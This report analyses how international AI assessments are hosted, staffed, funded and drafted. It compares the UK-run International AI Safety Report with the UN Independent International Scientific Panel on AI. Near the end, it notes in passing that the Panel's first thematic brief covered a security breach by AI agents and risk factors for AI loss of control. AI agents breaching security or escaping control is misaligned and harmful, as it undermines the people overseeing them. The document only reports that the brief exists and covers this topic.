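| University or institute under contract | High if it discloses industry funding | Comes from whoever commissions it | Fast and flexible | Only by agreement | Another institution can take the contract |
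| Scientific society | High among researchers; close to industry | Little with governments | Tied to a yearly conference; relies on volunteers | Poor | Volunteers move on |
| Split between two hosts | High if the technical half is strong | Comes from the administrative half | Flexible, with some delay from coordination | Only by agreement | The other half can continue |

### How governments negotiated the UN Panel's secretariat

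Governments had a chance to choose a host deliberately when they designed the UN Panel. They had agreed in September 2024 to create it, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance where the Panel would present its findings. Costa Rica and Spain led talks on the details from January to August 2025.

The two countries' first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), placed the secretariat "within the UN, in coordination with UN agencies". The G77, a bloc of developing countries, responded on 14 March by requesting a structure close to the IPCC's. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), it asked for a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and independent scientists in the working groups. It had not settled its position on the exact wording about the secretariat, but agreed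 that the UN Secretariat should support the Panel.

The first full draft, known as the zero draft, followed five days later and had no plenary. It proposed one committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and another of 40 elected by the General Assembly, all serving as individuals. It did name hosts for the secretariat, which the Secretary-General would set up by drawing on ODET, ITU and UNESCO (draft reproduced with suggested edits by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, 2025). This is close to what the High-level Advisory Body had recommended.

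In May the draft moved towards the developing countries' position. CADE, a project that followed the talks, describes the draft's new "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The Plenary would meet twice a year, give the Panel input, and elect half of the committee that chooses the Panel's members.

The United Nations draft of 4 June again left out the plenary. It also dropped the three named hosts and called for secretariat support "within existing resources", a limit absent from the zero draft. In a covering letter, the facilitators said they had used delegations' edits and added their own compromises where delegations disagreed (United Nations, 2025). Later that month Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights group, reported that the talks were still difficult. A third United Nations revision then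 added a reference to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together UN entities working on AI.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for "appropriate Secretariat support" and leaves the Secretary-General to arrange it "within existing resources and mandates", using capacities from across the UN system. On 17 July the facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated a fourth revision of the text under a "silence procedure", by which it would pass unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The Assembly adopted a slightly different version on 26 August, with the secretariat clause almost unchanged.

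Citizen Digital's *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* identifies Oweke as the G77's lead negotiator. Oweke gives a political explanation for these changes. Developing countries wanted more influence over nominations and a light link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any such link. Oweke adds that governments did not want to give the secretariat to ODET and preferred to use the wider expertise in the inter-agency group.

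Other records support the first part of this account. The plenary was in one draft but not the next. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said it had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence, according to a United Nations press release. The G77 told the same meeting that it had been flexible but wanted continuity under "a strong intergovernmental framework". The two sides evidently disagreed about how close governments should be to the Panel, although both described their own positions more favourably than Oweke describes the position of the richer countries.

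There is less evidence about ODET. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* confirms that the June draft removed the names of specific UN entities. But that draft dropped ITU and UNESCO as well as ODET, and none of the drafts gives a reason. Governments may have distrusted ODET in particular, or they may have wanted to avoid choosing between competing agencies. The new limit on resources suggests that some also worried about cost. Outside researchers were less wary of ODET. Morse and colleagues wanted it to run the selection of experts because it had done this well for the High-level Advisory Body.

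The developing countries won some concessions, although governments cannot direct the Panel's work. The Panel's co-chairs must update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. Under the final text, the Secretary-General must also give due consideration to candidates whom governments nominate, a phrase that the United Nations had left out of the fourth revision.

The resolution leaves much about the secretariat undecided. It does not name a lead office or say how many staff there should be, who appoints them, or whether they may draft. It sets no budget beyond existing resources and no rules of procedure for the Panel. It encourages voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies, as long as they are public. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in a review during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, and a specialist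 considering a job at the secretariat would want to know what happens after that.

ODET still ended up coordinating the Panel's secretariat. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* records the announcer at the July 2026 Global Dialogue welcoming the heads of ITU and UNESCO and the UN's digital envoy as leaders of the Dialogue's "joint secretariat entities". These were the same three organisations that the zero draft had named. When governments deleted the names, they mainly lost the chance to specify what each organisation should do.

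### Which question to settle first

Legitimacy should be the first criterion for choosing a host, because a secretariat can contract for technical expertise but not for the trust of governments. The other criteria then narrow the choice.

1. Which governments need to regard the report as theirs? If the answer is all of them, administration belongs in a UN office. If a smaller group is enough, a national institute or the OECD can do the job, probably sooner. A report meant mainly for researchers could sit in a university.
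2. Will governments vote on the text or the budget? If so, the host should be an intergovernmental body that already has rules for such votes. A two-thirds majority, as Morse and colleagues suggest, would keep a few governments from blocking publication. If governments will not vote, any of the hosts could support a yearly report.
3. How much of the searching and drafting will staff do? A UN office can organise meetings and translations by itself. For substantial technical work, it should contract a university or independent institute, for long enough to cover several editions.
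4. Does the assessment need confidential evidence? Most of the time it can ask national institutes to publish what they are able to, and keep its secretariat outside them. If authors regularly need to see restricted material, a national institute is the only strong candidate, at a considerable cost in legitimacy.
5. Who takes over if the host leaves? If nobody can, it is safer to have two hosts. The agreement should set a notice period and say who owns the drafts, the reference database and the reviewers' comments.

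For an annual assessment that every government should be able to trust, this sequence favours a UN office for administration and a university or independent institute for technical support. The UN Panel already has the UN office. A national institute is a reasonable host for the Safety Report, which involves fewer governments and for which speed matters more, but the UK and its partners still have to agree on who would take over from the institute.

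## The International AI Safety Report, run from a national institute

The Safety Report shows how far one government can take an international assessment if it pays the writers and lends its own staff. At Bletchley in November 2023, the UK government promised that the report would appear before the next summit, and the interim version met that deadline. The government published the report's rules in February 2024 and said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. Like the IPCC's rules, they separate scientists, support staff and government nominees, but no government votes on the leadership or the text.

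### Who does what

A British minister appoints the chair, Yoshua Bengio. Bengio chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers, most of them well-known researchers. The UK government expects members of the Expert Advisory Panel to comment on drafts and to promote the findings in their own countries. The members include academics, officials and people who work in industry. In 2025, for example, Canada nominated its chief science adviser and Japan nominated a researcher from Sony. The UK nominated the chief scientific adviser of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that AISI belongs to.

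AISI and Mila run the process together. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from Bengio's office, places the secretariat in AISI, but Mila supplied more than a third of the secretariat's staff for the 2026 edition.

The table counts the people and organisations credited in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and the second full edition (Bengio and colleagues).

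| Role | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scientific lead | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lead writers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chapter leads | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Core writers | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other writers | 15 | 28 | 24 |
| Advisers to the chair | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Secretariat, AISI | Names not given | 8 | 9 |
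| Secretariat, Mila | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Civil-society reviewers | No separate round | 19 | 30 |
| Company reviewers | No separate round | 14 | 18 |

The number of writers nearly doubled between the interim report and the first full edition, then levelled off. After that, the main change was in how they were organised. The 2025 edition had a scientific lead and a lead writer above 28 others. The 2026 edition added a middle layer of chapter leads and core writers.

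The headcounts are a poor measure of hours worked, since some of the 24 other writers may have contributed only a few pages. One of them, a PhD student, co-wrote the section on current capabilities, according to the University of Cambridge.

The credits also show how much experience carried over. Of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition, 13 had written for the previous one, and 23 of the 24 senior advisers had also advised on it. Half of the ten secretariat staff from January 2025 were still there. Both writing leads changed, but the previous leads, Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, stayed on to plan the new edition and then became consultants to their successors. This handover, which required two extra posts, was better than the IPCC usually manages.

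### Producing the 2026 edition

Planning for the second report started in February 2025, within weeks of the first full edition, and lasted until July. The 2024 rules formally applied only to the first report and called for a review before any others. The UK government's web page on the rules, updated in July 2025, describes much the same process for the second report.

The first big decision was how far to narrow the scope, and Bengio consulted widely before making it. The 2025 edition had six sections on systemic risks, and the 2026 edition has two, on labour markets and human autonomy. The sections removed included those on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research. Many developing countries would probably have kept the section on the research gap, but panel members can only advise on scope.

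DSIT's contract with Mila, which paid for the writers, began on 3 June 2025. Outside specialists read early drafts of individual parts, and the acknowledgements list about 70 informal reviewers. The team then combined the parts into one draft and sent it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and the companies and civil-society groups. The interim report had relied mostly on the panel and the advisers, and in May 2024 the UK government announced that it would open the process to industry and civil society.

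The company reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI was not on the 2025 list. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, was on the 2025 list but not the 2026 one, which is a loss because the report needs information about what Chinese companies are building.

None of these reviewers can demand a change. The writers consider each comment and use it "where appropriate", in the words of the 2026 edition. The UK government's 2024 rules give the panel a few more rights than other reviewers have. Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice per report. If members disagree, he and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if they find none, he decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

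The interim report has a one-page section headed "Differing views". The contents pages of the two full editions list no similar section. Perhaps the later drafts caused fewer disputes, or members did not think a note at the back was worth the effort.

Unlike IPCC authors, the report's writers do not have to answer comments in writing. This saves a great deal of time, but a government whose comment the writers ignored may never learn why, and an outsider cannot check whether a company's comments had more influence than a charity's.

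The last stages were citation checks, copyediting and translation. The acknowledgements name one person who helped check and format the citations. The translators started early this time. Contracts Finder (2025), a UK government register, lists a contract to translate the report, starting in September 2025, more than four months before publication.

Bengio's office released the finished report on 3 February 2026, exactly eight months after Mila's contract began and before that month's AI summit in India.

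### Why the team added Key Updates

The first full edition was out of date before the UK published it on 29 January 2025, because the writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024. In those eight weeks, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had beaten all earlier models on several hard tests of programming and reasoning, including a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought would remain out of reach for longer. The text was already closed, so he added a signed note at the front, telling readers to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had become more capable since the team wrote them.

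A note from the chair was a reasonable way to handle one late announcement, but 2025 brought a steady stream of them. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cites a study of the longest software tasks that the best AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate, with length measured by how long a person takes. That length rose from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. By autumn, an official relying on the January report would have been badly misinformed.

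The team therefore published two Key Updates before the next full edition. The first, which the UK government issued in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management.

The updates had smaller writing groups than the full edition. Each credits two lead writers, plus 16 other writers for the first update and 11 for the second. Both also credit the panel and 23 senior advisers, but no companies or civil-society groups, so the review was probably lighter. Leaving those groups out is a sensible way to save time on a short paper, but they include some of the people most likely to spot an error about a particular product.

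Most of the extra work fell on nine people. The two lead writers, three chapter leads and four core writers of the 2026 edition also worked on both updates. They helped produce three publications in about four months, while the full draft was going through review. In the previous cycle, the interim report and the first full edition were eight months apart. The secretariat grew from 10 people in January 2025 to 14 by October.

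Some of the work on the updates was probably reused in the full edition. Together, the updates covered much the same topics as its three chapters, on capabilities, risks and risk management, and every regular writer on the updates also wrote for the full edition. An AI secretariat would get more for its money by planning short papers as early versions of later chapters than by treating them as separate projects. But it would need a core team with enough paid time to write all year, which volunteers giving a few days a month cannot provide.

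### Who pays, and what the British imprint means

The UK government pays for the writing through Mila. It awarded Mila £200,000 for the interim report and the first full edition, in a contract dated August 2024, three months after the interim report came out. For the second edition, the amount rose to £720,000. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice, says that AISI needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the writers, along with designers, proofreaders and a copyeditor. The translation contract added £62,820.

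If all of the £720,000 had gone to the 33 writers, they would have received an average of about £22,000. The true average must be lower, because the contract also covered other staff. The total is close to what Japan pays for its IPCC support unit over a similar period, and it excludes the cost of AISI's own nine secretariat staff.

DSIT gave Mila the contract without competition for two reasons. The first was that the writers should be accountable to Bengio, and employing them through his own institute linked them to him directly. This makes sense, and it also keeps the writers off the government's payroll. The second was Mila's technical expertise, including its many deep learning researchers. This reason is less convincing, because only one of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition gave Mila as an affiliation. Mila served mainly as an employer and a source of secretariat staff. Another research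 institute could probably have filled that role, although a chair would be less comfortable with writers who worked for someone else.

The British role is smaller than the legal notices suggest. The interim report is marked "Crown copyright", and the two full editions are marked "Crown owned". Crown copyright normally covers work by civil servants, while "Crown owned" usually means that other people wrote the text and transferred the rights to the government. The contact address for questions is at DSIT, which also numbered the 2025 publications in its own research series. Each edition has a disclaimer that the governments supporting it, including the UK, are not thereby endorsing its findings.

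The UK government owns the text and releases it under an open licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and republish it as long as they credit the source. A new host could therefore build on the old editions without asking the government for permission. But the licence covers only what the UK has published, and a successor would also want the reviewers' comments, the unpublished drafts and the reference database.

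Ministers contribute forewords, which can go further than the report itself. A UK minister has written or co-written one for every edition, and each edition also has one from a minister of the country hosting the next summit. In the 2026 edition, for example, India's technology minister calls for fair access to computing power and data. The report's writers could not have made that recommendation, and a careless reader could mistake it for one of their findings.

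The rules give Bengio final authority over the report's wording, while the 2026 edition says that the writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content" under his leadership. These statements conflict only if Bengio and the writers disagree, in which case the rules would favour him. In the forewords to the first two publications, Bengio wrote that the UK's agreement to the scientists' complete independence had been important to him.

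There is no public sign that the UK has broken that promise. Its influence comes from its power to decide whether there will be another edition and who will chair it. Bengio's appointment for the 2026 edition was a 12-month extension that needed the Secretary of State's agreement. A government that disliked a report could let the chair's appointment lapse rather than edit the report.

### The United States declines to back the 2026 edition

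The 2024 and 2025 credits list a US Commerce Department official among the panel's members. The 2026 edition omits the US and lists 29 countries instead of 30. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

The decision seems to have come late. The second Key Update still counted 30 countries in November 2025, less than three months before publication. The US government has given no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The government may have objected to something in the text. The decision may also have been part of a general withdrawal from international bodies, since the US left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

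The practical effect on the 2026 edition was small. The writers already had the American comments, and publication did not require American consent. Nine of the 33 writers worked at US universities, and the largest American AI companies still reviewed the draft. The US had not been paying for the report either. Under line-by-line approval, the same objection could have delayed publication for months or forced the writers to weaken the text.

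The political damage is harder to measure. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the US government has the most power over them, and it can now say that it never accepted the report's findings. The panel was also a way to get those findings to officials in Washington. If other governments do the same, the Safety Report will no longer be able to claim to be international, even though it will keep its scientists.

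Under the rules, the US could have stayed on the panel and had its disagreement printed in the report instead of leaving. Readers would then have known what the objection was. Future rules could encourage this by asking any government that leaves to submit a short statement for publication.

### The next edition

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement of a third edition, a new host, new funding or a further extension of Bengio's term as chair. DSIT's contract with Mila ended on 31 March 2026, eight weeks after the second edition came out, and no successor contract seems to be public.

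The lack of an announcement does not show that the series has ended. AISI could be doing the work with its own staff, or the UK could be negotiating privately with a new host. But in the previous cycle, by April DSIT had published its plan to hire Mila, by June Mila's contract had started, and by October the first Key Update was out. A third edition in early 2027 would have to be on a very different timetable or funded from somewhere else.

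As far as is publicly known, the UK is still committed to providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term home. DSIT said in January 2025 that the choice of home would depend on talks at the UN, in the network of national institutes and elsewhere. The UN talks have since produced the UN Panel rather than a long-term home for the report. Mila reports that Bengio and several members of its community contributed to the Panel's first report, so some of the people who would produce a third Safety Report have taken on other work.

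The UK could also meet its commitment to provide a secretariat with only two officials and a website, because the commitment does not specify funding for writers, how many staff AISI will assign or how often the report will appear.

### How well the arrangement works

The arrangement is fast partly because its rules let one person settle disputes and require no government approval, and another host could copy those rules. The summits also helped by giving the team fixed deadlines. The first full edition was due under the rules by the end of 2024, and it was only a month late.

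The report is also technically strong, judging by who took part. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. A text that both have advised on is less likely to leave out one side's evidence, although being listed as an adviser doesn't prove that either agreed with it. Praise from specialists also needs some caution, because Bommasani, who considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available, has been one of its writers since the interim report.

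Its political legitimacy has not grown in the same way. The UK's guest list for a 2023 summit still determines which countries can nominate a panel member. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries among them. Under the 2024 rules, the panel's membership should be reviewed after each summit. Two summits later, the only changes were that the OECD had joined and the US had left. Inviting twenty more countries to comment would give the secretariat more work but would not slow decisions, because the chair would still make them.

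The report's greatest weakness is still its dependence on the UK. If the UK government's priorities changed, the report could lose its chair, the writers' pay and most of its secretariat within a year. Judging by the writers' contracts so far, this would take little notice. AISI would still have its technical staff, but they would be doing other work.

Some of this would be cheap to fix. A contract covering two or three editions would let Mila keep a core team between reports, and a written handover plan could specify who gets the unpublished material. Other governments could also share the cost. If the 29 countries that backed the 2026 edition split the contracts with Mila and the translators equally, each would pay about £27,000. The cost would still be small for most of them if they also covered the salaries of AISI's secretariat staff, so the obstacle to a more secure arrangement is probably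 the lack of any agreement on who should be in charge, rather than money.

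## The UN scientific panel, run from the UN Secretariat

The UN Panel has the secure mandate that the Safety Report lacks, but much less paid help with writing. Its 40 members work unpaid, and three people helped them draft their first report.

### How the 40 members got their seats

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Its own employees could not apply. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to submit a form and a CV of no more than three pages, in English. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 got a seat on the panel. By comparison, about one in six candidates became an author or editor in the current IPCC cycle.

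The UN announced the Secretary-General's choices on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Governments had been able to nominate people earlier, but the General Assembly received 40 names for 40 seats, so they had no other candidates to choose from.

Governments had created the Panel by consensus, but they appointed its members by a recorded vote later in February, over the objection of the United States. Under a consensus rule like the IPCC's, that objection could have left the Panel without members. Two of the appointees, the computer scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American, and two is the most any country may have. But the US also declined to back the Safety Report that month, so it has distanced itself from both assessments.

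The members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. Only three African countries have a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel. The Assembly's rules limit how many members can share a nationality or an employer, but do not cover where members work. Four of the eight African members hold university posts in Europe or North America, according to the biographies on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page. The members from Iran and from Saint Kitts and Nevis both work at American universities. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, the maximum. These affiliations partly reflect where AI researchers find jobs and probably help the Panel's technical credibility, but they are less useful to a government that hoped for a member who knows its own hospitals and schools.

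The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. The founding resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio had released the second full Safety Report four weeks earlier, so he had just been through the whole process of producing an international assessment.

### A secretariat of 21, mostly on loan or doing other jobs

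The credits of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* name 21 people in the secretariat.

| Heading in the credits | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | ODET |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting support | 3 | United Nations University (UNU) |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), the UN human rights office (2), the UN Industrial Development Organization (1), the Department of Peace Operations (1) |

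The coordinator is Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's digital envoy, who also runs ODET. Gill's eight colleagues handled planning, money, travel and publicity. The three drafters came from UNU, the UN's research university. The credits list nine rapporteurs without describing their work. At the UN, a rapporteur usually records a group's discussion and reports on it. The Panel had seven working groups, so each could have had at least one rapporteur.

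The credits do not list qualifications either, so the number of AI specialists on the staff is unclear, though the headings give some indication. A drafter on this report could hardly do the job without understanding AI research. A rapporteur would find that knowledge useful, and staff who arranged travel to Madrid would not need it. On that reading, only three of the 21 jobs clearly required AI expertise. The staff has no equivalent of the science team in the IPCC's Working Group I unit.

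Governments limited the secretariat to existing resources, so the obvious way to staff it was to borrow people who already had UN jobs. Borrowing was quick enough for the Panel to hold its first meeting less than three weeks after its members' terms began, which would have been impossible if the UN had needed to advertise 21 posts. But borrowed staff have other managers, who can ask for them back.

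The UN also lent expertise unevenly. The Panel wrote about jobs, health, children and the environment, but its credits list nobody from the UN agencies responsible for those subjects. They do list someone from the peacekeeping department, although the Panel is not allowed to cover military AI. Panel members could still read the missing agencies' publications, but a rapporteur from the labour agency would have known which employment studies were about to appear and which ones its own economists distrusted.

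The UN departments that handle conference documents, communications and maps also worked on the report, though they are not in the list of 21. In July, the Panel published the executive summary in all six official UN languages and the full report in English and French. A secretariat at a university would have had to pay outside firms for much of this work.

### Who gives the drafters instructions

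According to a footnote to the credits, the three drafters report to the Panel on the content and language of the text, and to UNU on administrative matters. They must also meet the secretariat's deadlines, follow its coordination requirements and show it what they write. The stated purpose of this arrangement is to ensure the Panel's scientific independence.

One sentence in the report's governance section shows why this could matter. It describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The UN has an obvious interest in that sentence, though nothing suggests that its staff asked for it, and the Panel's members may well believe it. If an official at ODET had wanted stronger wording, the drafters could have answered that only the Panel could change the text. They wouldn't have had to worry much about their jobs, because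 the official would not have been their line manager.

The members have similar protection as UN "experts on mission", a legal status under which each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

The footnote does not specify which of the 40 people on "the Panel" can instruct a drafter, or what happens when two of them give opposite instructions. It also does not specify who chose the drafters or who decides whether they stay. If UNU decides alone, the drafters depend on another UN body that does its own research on AI policy. ODET may see drafts, but no published rule covers whether its staff may comment on them.

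The footnote mentions no such arrangement for the rapporteurs. Their influence is less direct, but meeting notes often become the starting point for a draft. A rapporteur from an agency with its own AI programme could unintentionally give that programme more space.

Ressa told the General Assembly on 19 June that the Panel had set "clear and limited roles for the people who support us" and strict limits on who could enter its meetings and see its documents, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The British delegate asked there how panelists and non-panelists had divided the drafting, and whether the Panel would publish its methodology. Publishing those limits would do much to answer both questions. Critics want more than publication. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum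 and colleagues (2026) call for a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat.

A new secretariat could copy the split reporting line and improve it with little effort. It could name one co-chair to instruct the drafters, require that co-chair's agreement before anyone removes or replaces a drafter, and record every comment that host staff make on the text.

### Seventeen weeks from first meeting to publication

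| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Members' three-year terms begin |
| 3 March | First meeting; members elect the co-chairs |
| 22 April | Three-day meeting opens in Madrid |
| End of May | Approximate limit of the report's figures |
| 19 June | Co-chairs describe the finished report to the General Assembly |
| 1 July | Publication |
| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue in Geneva |

The Panel as a whole chose seven themes, and each member ranked the working groups they wanted to join. The groups covered AI science; uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance. The report's detailed findings chapter has one section for each group.

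Each group had a facilitator, a volunteer member who kept it on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole Panel. Facilitators had no extra say over the content. Any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. Bengio told the Assembly that this was meant to stop the groups from working in isolation or duplicating each other's work.

The Madrid meeting was the only time the Panel met in person. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, opened it in the lower house of parliament with a call for AI "governed by common rules for all", according to a news release from his office, La Moncloa's *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The Panel itself may not take policy positions like this one. Over the three days, the members settled the report's structure and scope and formed an editorial group, with at least one volunteer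 from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Bengio considered the meeting so valuable that he asked the Assembly for money to hold more.

Most of the writing came after Madrid. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the Panel wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to UN Transcripts. Bengio said most members had two or three meetings a week. At that rate, each would have attended 30 to 45 meetings by the time the co-chairs briefed the Assembly. The official total of more than 60 virtual meetings probably leaves out many working group sessions, since seven groups meeting weekly would have held more than 60 in nine weeks.

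The facilitators and the editorial group did administrative work, such as keeping groups on schedule and circulating drafts, that a larger secretariat would have done. This work does not require scientific expertise. Doing it themselves gave the members more control over the process but took time they could have spent on the evidence.

The UN Panel's report was more up to date when published than the first full Safety Report, which came out eight weeks after its writers stopped work. The Panel's figures ran through May, and the newest source with an exact date in its reference list is a news article from 1 June, a month before publication. The report is also much smaller, with 58 pages and 386 references. The 2026 Safety Report has about four times as many of each.

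The report, which three drafters had to assemble from the work of 40 people, shows signs of haste. At least a dozen works appear in the reference list more than once, including the 2026 Safety Report, and a study of machine translation in healthcare appears three times. This happens when several groups submit separate lists and nobody has time to merge them properly. The disclaimer at the front says that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where the Panel presumably meant "unanimous". These errors don't make any finding wrong, but a careful copyeditor would catch them.

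Outside reviewers might have caught them too. The Panel mentions no external review in its account of how it produced the report, which it describes as a foundation for wider consultation later. The ten weeks between Madrid and publication were too short for a review on the scale of the Safety Report's, but the resolution allows the Panel to consult outside experts informally, so it could have asked some of them to read a draft.

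### What the members had to agree on

The report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and the Panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. Bengio told the Assembly that each member had time to read the whole finished text and say yes or no to it. A member who said no could not stop publication but could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, though nobody did.

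The UN Panel's procedure falls between those of the other assessments. A single chair settles disputes over the Safety Report, and any government can hold up a sentence in an IPCC summary. The UN Panel needs most of its members to agree, but it has not published the number required, and Bengio spoke only of "a sufficient majority". The Panel has 40 members, and requiring 21 votes would produce quite different reports from requiring 35.

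Ressa described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because a group that must agree moves towards the centre and the most contested findings need the most evidence. This would be true if members disagreed only about how worried to be. But she also told the Assembly that the debate had ranged from risks to opportunities, and that members from developing countries had pressed the case for opportunities. Some hopeful claims may therefore have been left out as well. Readers cannot tell whether they were, because the Panel published no list of the points on which its members disagreed. A drafter could keep such a list during the editing with little extra work.

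Governments also disagree about what the Panel is for. At the June briefing, where at least 30 delegations spoke, China's delegate hoped for recommendations that were "practical, effective, and actionable", and the G77 asked whether the report would contain any. India's delegate warned the Panel to avoid policy prescription. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. The European Union had a long list of questions and promised more in writing. Preparing the answers is a job for the secretariat, though the credits do not mention it.

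### The limit on military AI

The resolution confines the Panel to "the non-military domain", so the Panel left out autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. It also left out military misuse of chemical and biological technologies, but kept misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups in scope.

Military and non-military uses are much harder to separate for a general-purpose AI model than for a weapon. A model that can find flaws in software is equally useful to a criminal gang and an army. The report should cover studies of what the model can do, but not studies of how an army uses it. The staff who search the literature have to make this distinction repeatedly, under scrutiny from governments. Russia's delegate told the June meeting that the Panel's work should deal purely with non-military uses.

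The exclusion makes it easier for rival powers to support the Panel, which has members from the US, China and Russia. It would also give a government that reads only the UN's assessment an incomplete picture of the risks from advanced AI.

### What has changed since July

Very little about the Panel's procedures has become public since the report came out. The resolution contains no rules of procedure because, as Oweke explains, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of governments decides such rules. The UN Panel's members have been making their own arrangements, such as the final sign-off they devised in Madrid, but they appear not to have published a full set of rules.

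The Panel may elect up to three vice-chairs, but its website listed none on 21 September 2026. The site still listed all 40 members that day. The resolution has no procedure for replacing a member who leaves. A replacement would presumably need a recommendation from the Secretary-General and another vote in the Assembly, which could take months.

Plans for consultation were still tentative in the summer. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the Panel might set up a way to consult experts and others outside it. In the report, the members promised "structured consultations" but gave no dates. They also listed subjects for thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. The first brief, in September, was instead about a security breach by AI agents that summer, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors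 for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The first comprehensive report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Panel had ten months for it from July 2026, more than twice as long as it had for the preliminary report. But if the Panel allows six weeks for outside review, a month to deal with the comments and another month for editing and translation, the first full draft would have to be ready by late January. The same members and staff are also producing briefs during this time.

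The Safety Report's team, which included paid writers, took eight months to write the 2026 edition. If the UN Panel wants something comparable, three drafters will probably not be enough. The simplest improvement would be to add six more from UNU or a university, roughly one for each working group. This would also free some of the facilitators' time.

The May report will probably be the only comprehensive one that governments have seen when they review the Panel's terms of reference, at the session that opens in September 2027. That review would be a good time to fix a problem with the members' terms, which all end on 11 February 2029. The resolution does not provide for staggering the terms or reappointing members. If the UN holds the 2029 Dialogue in the middle of the year, an entirely new Panel could have to produce a report within a few months of its appointment, as the first one did.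 Only the staff would have experience of the process, and many of them are on loan. Governments could avoid this by extending the terms of half the members by a year or two.

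## From published research to an agreed text

Staff who stay on after the experts' terms end can pass on a written procedure as well as their memories of the last report. The eleven-step procedure below combines what the two AI reports do with some of the IPCC's practices. It separates the work a technical team can do from the decisions only the appointed experts may make.

| Step | What the technical team does | What only the experts may decide |
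|---|---|---|
| 1. Frame the question | Proposes wording that evidence could answer | Which questions matter |
| 2. Search | Runs and logs the searches | Whether a whole area of research is missing |
| 3. Set inclusion rules | Drafts the rules and applies them | The rules themselves, and borderline cases |
| 4. Record who produced each study | Logs authors, funders, data and access to the model | Which ties readers need to know about |
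| 5. Weigh | Notes sample sizes, error ranges and attempts to repeat the result | How far to trust the study |
| 6. Draft | Turns conclusions into text and links each claim to its source | The conclusions |
| 7. Review | Sorts the comments and finds the evidence behind them | Which objections are right |
| 8. Settle disagreement | Sets out where the experts differ and why | Whether to agree, narrow the claim or print both views |
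| 9. State confidence | Checks that authors use the terms consistently | The level for each finding |
| 10. Freeze | Proposes a cut-off date and lists late studies | Exceptions |
| 11. Correct | Investigates reported errors and posts dated versions | Whether a finding changes |

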